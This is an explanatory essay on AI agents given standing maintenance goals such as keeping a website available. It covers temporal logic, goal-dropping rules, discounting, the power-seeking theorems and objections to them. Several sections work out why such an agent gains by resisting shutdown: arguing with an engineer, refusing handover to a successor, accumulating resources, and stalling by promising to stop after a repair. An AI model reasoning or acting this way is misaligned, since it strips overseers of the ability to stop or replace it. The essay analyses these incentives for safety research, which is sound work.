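# AI agents with standing maintenance goals: shutdown, resources, scope and limits

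## What a standing maintenance goal is

A standing maintenance goal is an instruction to an artificial agent to keep some condition true, with no point at which the job is complete. An artificial agent is software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, with little step-by-step direction from people. An achievement goal, by contrast, is complete once the agent has brought something about. AI safety researchers have reason to study standing goals separately, because when a job has no end it is harder to tell whether the agent will accept shutdown, how many resources it will gather in reserve and how far its work will spread.

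Suppose a company takes bookings through a website and gives an agent access to the servers. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for. On Monday the company tells the agent to move the website to a new server. The agent copies the files, switches the address over, checks that a test booking goes through and reports back. That job is now finished, and the agent would need a new reason to do anything to the server on Tuesday. The company then tells the agent to keep the booking website available. The website is already up, so there may be nothing to do yet. But this job has no end point, because a disk can fill up or a certificate can expire at any time. The condition the agent has to keep true, here "the website is available", is the maintained condition, or X for short.

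Companies sell agents for this sort of work in 2026, and customers use them to watch servers around the clock, respond to outages or keep a support inbox under control. Many of these agents run only when an alarm or a timer goes off, but the instruction stays in force between runs.

### Eventually and always

Linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system changes over time, has a symbol for each of the two instructions. Its formulas describe paths, which are infinite sequences of states the world might pass through. F p ("eventually p") is true of a path if p holds at some point on it, and G p ("always p") is true if p holds at every point. Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, gloss the first as "reach" and the second as "maintain". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives a standard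 reinforcement learning task as an example of each. In Mountain-Car, a car has to reach a goal at some point, and in Cart-Pole, a pole has to stay upright throughout.

The formulas differ in what a finite record can prove. Once the website runs on the new server, "eventually on the new server" is true, and nothing that happens later can make it false. Before the move, no amount of waiting proves that it will never happen. The reverse holds for G p. One outage proves that "always available" is false, but ten years without an outage do not prove it true, because there may be one in the eleventh.

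Yang and colleagues state this in terms of prefixes, the finite opening stretches of a path. A "guarantee" formula is true of a path if at least one prefix passes a fixed test, and a "safety" formula is true if every prefix passes. Some formulas belong to both classes because a known number of steps is enough to show whether they are true or false. One example is "Keep the website available until midnight on 31 December", since anyone with the server logs can tell on 1 January whether the agent succeeded. Without the date, no finite set of logs could confirm success. Yang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can learn to meet "always" goals with a guarantee of near-optimal results.

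Logicians call G p a safety property because it rules something out forever, and that something can be anything. The term therefore doesn't imply that the goal, or an agent pursuing it, is harmless. For example, "the stolen password always works" is also a safety property.

### What "keep" can mean

G p is the strictest reading of the company's instruction, under which the website must never fail. This reading is right for some conditions, such as keeping customers' card numbers secret, because no repair makes a leaked number secret again. But after the website's first outage, G p stays false whatever the agent does, so an agent that worked only to make G p true would have no more reason to restart the server than to leave it off. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues also reject the formula as too strong. They argue that things fall out of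 the desired condition and that maintaining them means restoring it.

In reactive maintenance, the agent waits until a condition p is false and then acts to restore it. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write this rule as G(¬p → F p). If p is "the website is up", the rule means that whenever the website is down, it eventually comes back. In their design a goal is either active or suspended. The agent activates the goal when it believes p is false, meaning only that p is false in its stored model of the world. It then makes a plan and carries it out, and suspends the goal once the plan has run and p holds.

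This formula puts no limit on the length of an outage. Whenever p holds, "eventually p" is trivially true, so the rule is equivalent to G F p, "at every point, p will be true then or later". A website that has been down for a month has not broken the rule, because it may still come back. No finite record can show that the rule has been met or broken.

Baral and colleagues, by contrast, argue that G F p is still too demanding. They imagine an agent that has to keep a customer-service inbox empty. It clears messages whenever it can, but customers can send them faster than it can clear them, so on some paths the inbox is never empty. The agent then fails to satisfy the formula, just like an agent that never opens a message. People don't usually blame a cleaner for the state of a room if its occupants keep sending the cleaner away.

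Their replacement, k-maintainability, separates the agent's moves from everyone else's. An agent k-maintains a condition if, from any situation that can arise while it follows its strategy, it can make the condition true within k steps as long as nothing outside interferes. If something does interfere, the count starts again from the resulting situation. Their worked example has two buffers with room for three objects each. The outside world drops objects into the first buffer. The agent can move them one at a time into the second buffer, then process and remove them one at a time. No strategy can ensure that the first buffer is ever empty again, since new objects may keep arriving. In the worst case, both buffers are full, and the agent needs three steps to clear the second buffer and three more to move the contents of the first across. So it can 6-maintain "the first buffer is empty", and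 with three further steps it can 9-maintain "both buffers are empty". If the possible states can be listed, a fast algorithm either finds such a strategy or shows that there is none.

The company might ask for the website to recover within fifteen minutes. If this is a promise about the world, that the site will never be down for longer than fifteen minutes, it is a safety property again, and a long power cut breaks it. Under k-maintainability, it is a promise about the agent, which will have the site up if given fifteen minutes without interference. That seems a fairer standard for an agent, but someone has to decide what counts as interference. A flood of traffic from an attacker surely does. However, the formal definition assigns every action to either the agent or its environment, so a company engineer who takes the server offline for an inspection is in the same class as the attacker.

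An agent can also maintain a goal proactively, which *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) defines as anticipating a violation and avoiding it. Reactive maintenance recovers from a violation after it happens. For example, a reactive agent restarts the booking server after it crashes, while a proactive one notices on Thursday that the disk will be full by Saturday and deletes old log files.

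*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) combines both kinds of response in one goal, following earlier work by Simon Duff, James Harland and John Thangarajah. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a common way to organise an agent's program.) Its example is a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 10 percent or more. If the charge drops below that level, the rover adopts a recovery goal of charging to at least 30 percent. If it predicts such a drop, it adopts a preventive goal of charging to at least 60 percent. Both are achievement goals and come to an end. The maintenance goal causes no activity directly; it monitors the battery and triggers the other two.

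An agent can save resources by predicting its own consumption. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, simulated a rover on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with a charging depot in the centre. Its battery held 40 units, and each move used one. The reactive versions could not predict their consumption, so they had to stay above 20 units to be able to return to the depot from wherever they reached that threshold. The proactive versions only had to keep more charge than the trip back would take. All versions visited every place on their lists, but the proactive version used less power on average over 100 runs with either of the two planning methods. Prediction would plausibly also save resources for an agent that never finishes, but this is an inference, because the rover's task was finite.

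Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that an agent may have to refrain from certain actions to keep a condition true. The website agent, for example, might put off a risky update until the busiest week of the year has passed. In the design that Wu and colleagues tested, an agent with no other goals and no violated condition does nothing. That is reasonable in their simulated world, where only the rover's own movements drain the battery, but servers deteriorate even when the agent does nothing.

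Hosting contracts commonly use another reading, a share of time, such as requiring the website to be available for 99.9 percent of each month. In a 30-day month, that allows about 43 minutes of outages. With a monthly period, the company can check the logs at the end of each month to see whether the target was met, even though the instruction continues into the next month. If the company instead asks for 99.9 percent "in the long run", no finite record can settle whether the target is met, because enough later uptime or downtime could reverse the result.

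### When the agent may drop the goal

Programmers who give agents explicit goals have to specify when a goal is dropped, and the rule that suits achievement goals doesn't suit maintenance goals well. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, describes GOAL, a programming language in which an agent cannot have as a goal anything it already believes to be true. This rule works for the move to the new server, because the goal disappears as soon as the website is there. But an agent with the goal "the website is available" would lose that goal whenever it believed the site was up, and would then have no reason to anticipate outages. This is consistent with GOAL's design, since the paper says that the language's goals are best thought of as achievement goals.

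In the design by van Riemsdijk and colleagues, an agent drops an achievement goal once it believes that it has succeeded or cannot succeed. It never drops a maintenance goal, but suspends it while X holds. To give a maintenance goal an end, the programmer must use a formula such as p U q, which means "p holds until q". Dastani and colleagues think an agent should drop a goal only for a good reason. Their example of a maintenance goal with an end is a scheduling assistant that books a meeting and then keeps the participants available until it takes place. If a goal has no such closing event, they use a statement that is never true as q.

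Other designs also specify when a maintenance goal can end. Wu and colleagues give each goal a time after which the agent drops it. Harland and colleagues give each goal a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent may drop the goal when either becomes true. The success condition for the rover's battery goal is "false", so the goal lasts as long as the rover unless the battery hardware fails. Harland and colleagues also distinguish dropping a goal from aborting it. An agent that drops a goal stops at once and leaves things as they are, while an agent that aborts first carries out clean-up steps, such as telling mission control that it is giving up. A website agent that drops its goal halfway through a database repair would leave the repair unfinished, which could do more harm than the original outage.

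*Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) proposes two measures of progress, because a maintenance goal is never complete in the way that an achievement goal can be. "Recovery complete" tracks how far the agent has got in restoring X after a failure. "Permanently complete" tracks how close the goal is to losing its relevance, and it can fall as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a rover has to keep its battery at 30 percent or more until it has explored a rock and a canyon. After it explores the rock, the goal is 50 percent permanently complete. The rover then finds four separate targets in the canyon, and the figure falls to 20 percent because it has explored one item out of five.

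This second measure doesn't apply to "Keep the booking website available", because there is nothing to count. In all these designs, the goal ends because a person added a date, an event or a failure condition to X. A programmer who writes a maintenance goal in one of these languages has to fill in the slot for that condition, even if only with "false", and so has to consider whether the goal should end. But a manager who types the instruction in plain English can leave out the condition without noticing.

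### States, actions and rewards

Much of the theory of agents uses numbers instead of formulas, and its basic model is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to fix the probabilities of what comes next, for example that the site is up, the disk is 80 percent full and no attack is under way. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as restart the server or wait. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state. A reward is a number that scores a state, such as 1 for each hour the website is available and 0 for each hour it is not.

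In a job without end these rewards add up to infinity under almost any policy that keeps the site running part of the time, so the plain total cannot rank one policy above another. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later period counts for less than the one before. The score of a path is then

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where Rᵢ is the reward i steps from now. For a website that never fails, this comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 1,000 if γ is 0.999. So the discount factor sets, very roughly, how many hours ahead count for the agent. With γ near 1 the agent is patient.

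Because actions have uncertain outcomes, one policy can lead to many different paths. Pistore and Vardi describe the two extreme demands a planner can make, that the goal hold on every possible path or on at least one. The first is often impossible to meet, and the second is far too weak. Decision theory instead uses expected utility. A utility is a number that scores a whole course of events, such as the discounted total above, and a policy's expected utility is the average of these scores, with each path weighted by its probability.

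Two agents with the goal of keeping the website available can act in opposite ways, depending on how the goal is defined. Suppose the booking server shows signs of trouble, and one agent maximizes the expected number of good hours over the next 100, without discounting. A restart means one hour offline and then 99 good hours. Leaving the server alone gives a 98 percent chance of 100 good hours and a 2 percent chance of a crash that leaves only 20, so the expected number is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 20 = 98.4. This agent therefore restarts the server. The other agent has the objective that Yang and colleagues attach to a logical formula, which is to make the formula true with the highest possible probability. If the formula requires unbroken availability over those 100 hours, a restart is certain to make it false, while leaving the server alone has a 98 percent chance of making it true. This agent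 therefore leaves the server alone.

A terminal state is one that a process can never leave once it enters. An achievement goal, such as moving a website to a new server, fits this easily because the process can end once the website has moved and the agent has collected its reward. A standing goal such as "keep the website available" has no terminal state in which the agent has succeeded. Modellers often treat the agent's shutdown as a terminal state too, and in a model of the standing goal it may be the only one.

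## Why the goal gives no point at which to stop

Some achievement goals also give an agent no point at which to stop. The best-known example is the enchanted broomstick in Disney's film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, turned the scene into a problem in decision theory. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the broomstick has a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

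This utility is capped, so the broomstick gains nothing by filling a second cauldron. But it maximizes expected utility, and with only two possible scores, that means maximizing the probability that the cauldron is full. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why this probability never reaches 1. The broomstick's cameras may be faulty, or its memory may be wrong. Under Cromwell's rule, a maxim of probability theory, a reasoner should never be completely certain about such things. Adding one more bucket makes a full cauldron very slightly more likely. There can then be an endless series of policies, each with more effort and slightly higher expected utility than the last. A deadline doesn't solve this, because the broomstick can still put in as much effort as possible before then.

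Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, supposes that the broomstick is already 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full. If it has resources to spare, it will use them to increase its certainty, perhaps in case the cauldron has a leak. Nick Bostrom has a similar example about an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, gives a shorter version with ten paperclips. Once the agent seems to have made ten, it always does better by becoming more certain of the number than by stopping.

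At 99.9 percent, though, all further pouring can add at most 0.001 to the broomstick's expected utility, so even a small penalty for each bucket would soon outweigh the gain. An agent with a standing goal usually has much more left to gain.

### Certainty about today leaves tomorrow open

Even if the agent that looks after the booking website is certain that the site is up, it still has work to do, because the site may fail tomorrow. A broomstick could stop once it was certain that its cauldron was full. Yudkowsky contrasts the cauldron with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot with that goal would have to optimize everything, everywhere, for all time. A standing goal about one website covers much less of the world, but it also has no end date.

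The hazard, h, is the chance that X fails in one period, given that it has held so far. If h is 0.001 a day, the chance that the site gets through T days without a failure is (1 − h)ᵀ, which is 0.69 for a year and 0.026 for ten years. Suppose the agent can halve the hazard, for instance by adding a second server. This raises the chance of getting through one day by 0.0005, and the chance of getting through a year by 0.14, from 0.69 to 0.83. The agent therefore has a strong reason to add the server if it looks a year ahead, but almost none if it looks only one day ahead.

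A record of past success doesn't bring the agent any closer to finishing its job. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that a constant hazard is memoryless. If the risk of an outage is constant, a website that has been up for a decade is as likely to fail tomorrow as one that has been up for a day.

The discount factor γ fits easily into this calculation. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated bodies to move within safe limits, and they multiply the discount factor by the chance of surviving each step. If a day with the site up scores 1, the discounted time until the first failure is

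1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

With γ at 0.9, halving h from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises this value only from 9.91 to 9.96, because even a site that never failed would score 10. With γ at 0.999, the same change raises the value from 500 to 667, out of a possible 1,000.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, interpret the discount factor as the chance that the process continues for another step, so an agent with a γ of 0.9 acts as if its job will last about ten days, and one with a γ of 0.999 acts as if it will last about a thousand. A discounted score can therefore be close to its maximum even when failure is almost certain in the long run. The agent with a γ of 0.9 scores 9.91 out of 10 with a site that has a 97 percent chance of failing within ten years.

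### Four readings of "keep X true"

How much effort the agent has reason to make depends on what it maximizes. On the strictest reading, the agent maximizes the chance that X never fails. Over any fixed period, more effort always improves that chance by lowering the hazard, which is the risk of failure at any given moment. But if the job has no end, any constant hazard above zero leads to failure eventually, so all policies with such a hazard tie with a score of zero.

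*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) breaks such ties by comparing policies over all long but finite horizons. One policy "overtakes" another if, from some period onwards, it always has the lower probability of having failed. This test can favour drastic measures. Suppose an agent can either leave an old server alone or rebuild it. If the agent leaves it alone, the site has an 11 percent chance of failing in each period. Rebuilding has a 50 percent chance of breaking the site at once, but if the site survives, its chance of failing falls to 10 percent in each later period. (The numbers come from the paper's example about reaching a state, applied here to avoiding one.) From the 53rd period on, rebuilding gives the site a better chance of never having failed, so it overtakes leaving the server alone. By then, however,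 that chance is only about 0.2 percent under either policy, and the average time to the first failure is 6 periods with the rebuild and 9 without it.

An agent that maximizes discounted time until the first failure would leave that server alone. But this second reading, the discounted time for which X holds, can also include the time after a repair. Suppose γ is 0.999, h is 0.001 and every outage lasts one day. The site is then up for 999.0 of a possible 1,000 discounted days, and halving the hazard adds only half a day, compared with 167 days when the first failure was final. The strong incentive to prevent failures therefore comes mostly from failures that the agent cannot repair, and its own shutdown may be one of them.

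The third reading is the long-run share of time for which X holds. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls discounting a "crutch" for researchers whose real interest is long-term average performance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that discounting approximates long-run behaviour well only if the discount factor is very close to 1. If the site averages 1,000 good days between one-day outages, it is up 99.90 percent of the time. Halving either the hazard or the length of each outage raises this to 99.95 percent. Further halvings still raise the score, but each adds about half as much as the last.

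Under the fourth reading, the agent only has to meet a threshold. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's guide to running reliable services, treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. Google's engineers want to exceed the target, but not by much, because a customer whose phone works 99 percent of the time can't tell 99.99 percent availability from 99.999 percent.

Whether a threshold lets the agent stop depends on whether it applies to availability or to expected utility. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 for every month with at least 99.9 percent availability and 0 for any other month. As in the cauldron example, a maximizer would keep working to make a good month slightly more probable. Arbital contrasts this with an agent that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least, say, 0.95. Once that agent has found such a policy, it has no reason to look for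 a better one. This approach, called satisficing, has other problems.

Even this kind of threshold becomes stricter over time if it applies to the whole record. A 95 percent chance of one unbroken year requires a daily hazard of about 0.00014, and the same chance of ten unbroken years requires about 0.000014. The threshold gives a stable stopping point only if it applies to each month or year separately. On the other three readings, a maximizer that faces no penalty for its actions can always improve its score as long as some hazard remains and the maximizer can keep lowering it.

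### What effort costs

The best reply to the whole argument is that effort uses resources. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that nobody would pay the electricity bill for an agent that never stops optimizing. Returns also diminish, so even a maximizer should reach a point where the next improvement would take more resources than it is worth.

Google's engineers make this calculation for real services. In their example, a service with $1 million in revenue could go from 99.9 to 99.99 percent availability. The extra 0.09 percent is worth $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less. They also warn that each improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before.

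The agent's time horizon matters when a one-off cost brings a lasting benefit. Suppose the $1 million is yearly revenue, the first improvement costs $500, and the next one, to 99.999 percent, costs $50,000. The first brings in $900 a year, so it pays for itself within a year. The second brings in only $90 a year, so it takes more than 550 years to pay off. At these prices, even a very patient agent would stop early. If the improvement means renting extra machines every year, the horizon makes no difference, because the agent compares $900 with a year's rent.

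The horizon matters much more when the first failure is final. The table below uses the formula for discounted time until the first failure, starting from a hazard of 0.001 a day. The agent can halve the hazard as often as it likes, but each halving brings an upfront loss, measured in good days (days with the site up). In the third column, the loss is one good day for every halving. In the last column, it is one good day for the first halving and doubles with each later one.

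| Discount factor | Value of the first halving, in good days | Halvings worth buying at a fixed price | Halvings worth buying at a doubling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 167 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.9999 | 758 | 16 | 8 |

The reply is correct that a maximizer stops somewhere when effort is penalized, but a more patient agent goes further before stopping. Under the fixed penalty, the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 does nothing, while the one with 0.9999 reduces the hazard by a factor of about 65,000. Under steeper penalties, the reduction still grows with patience, but more slowly.

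The calculation also assumes that the agent's score falls as it uses more resources. The broomstick's utility includes no penalty for using water, and the goal "Keep the booking website available" doesn't include the server bill. If the company pays that bill, the agent has no reason to keep it low for the company's sake. A programmer can add a price for computing time, but the objective may still leave out other harms. Yudkowsky points out that Mickey also cares about whether the workshop floods and whether people get killed, and the broomstick's utility includes neither.

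The goal itself may still give an agent reasons to hold back. The forum post *Arbitrary Intelligence does not imply a maximally greedy algorithm* objects that a clever broomstick would save water for later and avoid a conflict with everyone else who needs it. A commenter replies that "the cauldron is full now" and "the cauldron will be full in future" are different goals, and that the broomstick has only the first. This reply may work for the cauldron, but it fails for a standing goal, which is about the future. The website agent would have a good reason not to spend its whole budget today or provoke the company's engineers. But it would be saving the money for later upkeep, which gives it a reason to spread out its efforts or build up a stockpile, but no point at which to stop.

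On the long-run-share reading, only recurring losses can make an agent stop. One-off losses don't limit its effort, even if the objective subtracts them, because any finite loss averages out to zero over endless time. An agent that maximized the long-run average of benefits minus losses would therefore accept any finite one-off loss in exchange for a permanent gain, however small.

"Never fail" is different again, because a longer horizon doesn't always make an improvement more valuable. Halving the hazard from 0.001 raises the chance of an unbroken record by 0.14 over one year. The gain peaks at 0.25 after about 3.8 years, when the chance is 0.50 with the improvement and 0.25 without it. It then falls to 0.135 at ten years and to about one in 85 million at a hundred years. The gain is smaller over short periods because the site would probably survive without the improvement, and over very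 long ones because it would probably fail even with it. An agent that cared only about an unbroken century would give up almost nothing for this improvement.

The decline is much slower if the agent doesn't know the hazard. For an uncertain hazard that is exponentially distributed with mean k, Fedus and colleagues give the chance of surviving until time t as 1/(1 + kt). If the mean is 0.001 a day, the chance of an unbroken ten years is 0.22, compared with 0.026 for a known hazard of 0.001 a day, because the true hazard may be very low. Halving the hazard then still adds 0.025 to the chance of an unbroken century.

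The decline also applies only to a fixed improvement. Suppose the agent halves the hazard every year, starting from 0.001 a day. If it ever stops, the hazard stays constant and the site will eventually fail with probability 1, whereas if it never stops, the chance that the site never fails is 0.48. No real agent could continue forever, but on the strictest reading of "keep", with no end date and no costs, its best policy would be to go on making improvements for as long as it can.

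## Why shutdown counts as failure, and what tests of agents show

Once the company has switched an agent off, the agent can't restart itself or a crashed server. If the booking website then goes down, it may stay down for good. An agent whose only goal is to keep the site up therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if its programmers never gave it the goal of surviving.

Suppose each day with the site up is worth 1, and each day after the agent's shutdown is worth 0. If the site would otherwise never fail, a shutdown tonight costs the agent

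γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

This loss is 9 good days if γ is 0.9 and 999 if γ is 0.999. The agent weighs it against what it would give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose arguing with the engineer has a 1 percent chance of preventing the shutdown and uses up one good day. The agent with a γ of 0.999 argues, because that chance is worth about ten good days to it. The agent with a γ of 0.9 doesn't, because the chance is worth less than a tenth of a good day.

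An agent with an achievement goal also has something to lose from a shutdown, but only until it finishes the job. Suppose that moving the website to a new server is worth 1 on completion, and the agent needs five more days. If it is shut down tonight, it loses at most 0.59 if γ is 0.9 and 0.995 if γ is 0.999. The loss would be 1,000 times larger if the company valued the move at 1,000 good days instead of one, but it would still drop to zero once the move was complete. The agent that keeps the site up has 999 good days to lose on its first day and still has 999 to lose ten years later, so the company can't avoid the conflict by waiting.

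The loss also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. If the site is down for a 30-day pause, the patient agent loses 29.5 good days. If the agent maximizes the long-run share of time that the site is up, a pause of any finite length doesn't lower its score, but a permanent shutdown loses it the whole score. If the goal is for the site never to fail, the agent loses its whole score at the first outage, and later outages make no difference.

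### When someone else can keep X true

The calculation so far assumes that X becomes false as soon as the agent stops, but few websites fail that quickly. Suppose that without the agent the site has a 1 percent chance of failing each day and nobody repairs it. With γ at 0.999, the site still provides 90 of the 999 good days, so the shutdown removes 909. With γ at 0.9, it provides 8.2 of the 9, so the shutdown removes less than one. The agent with the lower γ has little reason to object, because the site will probably outlast the ten days or so that carry most of the weight in its calculation.

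The company may also appoint a successor, such as a newer agent or a team of engineers. Let r be the probability that the successor keeps X true from then on, and suppose that otherwise X is false from then on. The loss shrinks to

(1 − r) × γ/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.999, the loss is 699 good days if r is 0.3, about 100 if r is 0.9 and about 10 if r is 0.99. So a patient agent with a 99 percent reliable successor still loses slightly more than an impatient agent with no successor. The loss is zero only if r is 1.

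A fairer comparison allows for the agent's own mistakes. If the agent has a 0.9 probability of keeping X true and its successor has a 0.95 probability, the patient agent gains about 50 good days by handing over, so it should prefer to be shut down. But it acts on its own estimates, and if it estimates its own probability at 0.99, it expects the handover to lose 40 good days. An agent that slightly overestimates its own reliability can therefore resist a handover that would serve its goal.

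All this holds only if the agent's goal is that X is kept true. If its goal is instead "I keep X true", r makes no difference, and the agent loses all 999 good days even if its successor is perfect. The temporal logic formula G p matches the first goal, because it describes only the state of the website, not who maintains it. But "Keep the booking website available" is an order to someone, and a system trained on such orders could learn either goal. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the company proposes a replacement.

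### What the theorems prove

The calculation above starts from a known goal, but two groups of researchers have asked how common the incentive is across many possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) study Markov decision processes with a finite number of states. They prove that average-optimal policies, which achieve the highest possible long-run average reward, tend not to end up in any given terminal state if the agent can also settle somewhere else. Because modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, Turner and colleagues conclude that these policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such situations.

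"Tend to" has an exact meaning here. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the ways to shuffle those rewards among the states favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up in the terminal state. Suppose an agent can settle in one of three states, "off" and two in which it keeps running, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Two of the six ways to assign these rewards give "off" the highest one. In the other four, the best policy is to stay on. With 99 running states and 100 different rewards, "off" gets the highest reward in only 1% of the assignments.

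The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. In a certain position, if the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game ends. The other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Not going left is therefore optimal under most ways of assigning rewards, including many unrelated to the game's real scoring.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take training into account by assuming that an agent has learned a goal that fits everything it did in training, though this may not be the goal its trainers intended. For example, researchers trained an agent on a game called CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted its training.

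Suppose the agent now enters a new situation in which one action shuts it down. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward of the shutdown state once, because the agent can visit it only once. Other states are recurrent, meaning that the agent can follow a policy that is certain to return to them. The reward of a recurrent state counts at every visit, with later visits discounted. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the discounted number of visits grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For a state that the agent can occupy every day, this number is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 1,000 if γ is 0.999. In the second case, the agent prefers shutdown only if its one-off reward is at least 1,000 times the daily reward for staying on.

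The next step is to swap rewards. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5, a recurrent state has a reward of 1, and the discounted number of visits to that state is 3. Shutting down then yields 5 and staying on yields 3, so the agent prefers shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down yields 1 and staying on yields 15. Training can't rule out the swapped goal, because the agent visited neither state during training. If n recurrent states allow such a swap, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

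Patience increases n. Suppose an agent can reach a state only once every 30 days, starting 30 days from now. The discounted number of visits is 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and about 33 when γ is 0.999. The swap is certain to work only if this number exceeds 1, so the state counts towards n only for the more patient agent.

A standing goal has the kind of reward this argument depends on, because "the website is up" can be true again every day. But the two papers score shutdown differently, which matters when the agent has a successor. In the model by Turner and colleagues, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward in every later period. If a successor will keep the site up, a modeller could set that reward at 1, and the agent would lose nothing by stopping. Under Krakovna and Kramar's scoring, the agent gets credit for only one day, even if its successor is perfect. Their scoring therefore suits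 the goal "I keep X true" better than the goal "X is kept true", which a successor could also meet.

### Objections from how agents are trained

Neither theorem is about the agents that companies build. Turner and colleagues note that their results cover only optimal policies in finite models, and that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They add that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some of the shuffled rewards are more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar assume, among other things, that the agent learns a goal at all, that training selects this goal at random from those consistent with it, and that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training.

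In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the random selection. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake. The person has never been in this situation, but has learned not to steal, and walks away. The number of other things the person could do with the snake makes little difference. According to Thorstad, current AI models also learn general features of situations, and a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. So a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour them in a new setting. Thorstad accepts a weaker worry, that training may include too few shutdown requests for a model to learn this, but the theorem doesn't address it.

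In a second paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad objects that an agent maximizes its own values, not shuffled versions of them. If its values favour shutdown, it shuts down, however many agents with shuffled values would have stayed on. Thorstad also argues that the same counting can favour a harmless outcome. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could answer that a sensible agent would see no real difference between all these states and a single one, but Thorstad argues that the number of states would then tell us little about shutdown either.

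These objections are strong against the claim that an arbitrary agent will resist shutdown, but much weaker against the calculation for a standing goal, which doesn't involve counting goals. If the agent is there to keep the website available, Dreamland is worth no more than shutdown, because the site goes unattended either way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a 2025 paper by Christian Tarsney, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but suggests that we may be able to predict little from it unless we know the agent's final goals. With a standing instruction, we know at least the principal's stated goal.

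The lack of optimality also matters less here than it might seem, because even a mediocre planner could notice that a website may fail when no one looks after it. It could also notice that saying "I'll stop after this repair" delays its shutdown.

A harder objection to the calculation is that an agent may have several goals. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's aims, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, a website agent may have learned to obey its principal as well as to keep the site up, so it would weigh obedience against its incentive to avoid shutdown. But a fixed preference for obedience may not be enough. If the agent treats disobeying as equivalent to losing 100 good days, it will accept a shutdown that loses it 9 good days but not one that loses it 999.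 A more patient agent loses more by being shut down, so it needs a stronger preference for obedience.

Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request carries information. People who ask an agent to stop may have seen a danger that it has missed, so an agent that cares about their welfare has reason to comply. This helps when the agent's goals include whatever the danger threatens. If its only goal is the website, a warning that it is harming the company in some other way gives it no reason to stop. (Elliott Thornley has proved related theorems about agents' preferences over shutdown.)

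Alexander Turner has since moved away from some of the arguments for AI risk. His essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says there isn't good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence on their own, without being prompted to do a large-scale task. He worries instead about people who turn models into agents and instruct them to complete large projects. Standing instructions fit this second concern because a person sets the goal and doesn't specify when it ends.

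### What agents did when asked to give way

If the incentive to survive comes from the goal, an agent with a finite job should risk its own survival when the job requires it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested this by telling agents in a simulated world to fetch a treasure with a lethal poison zone in the way. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the task every time, while the older GPT-4o often stopped at the edge of the zone or turned back. So at least some models put the job before their own survival. The experiment didn't include a standing job, which would make survival more useful to them.

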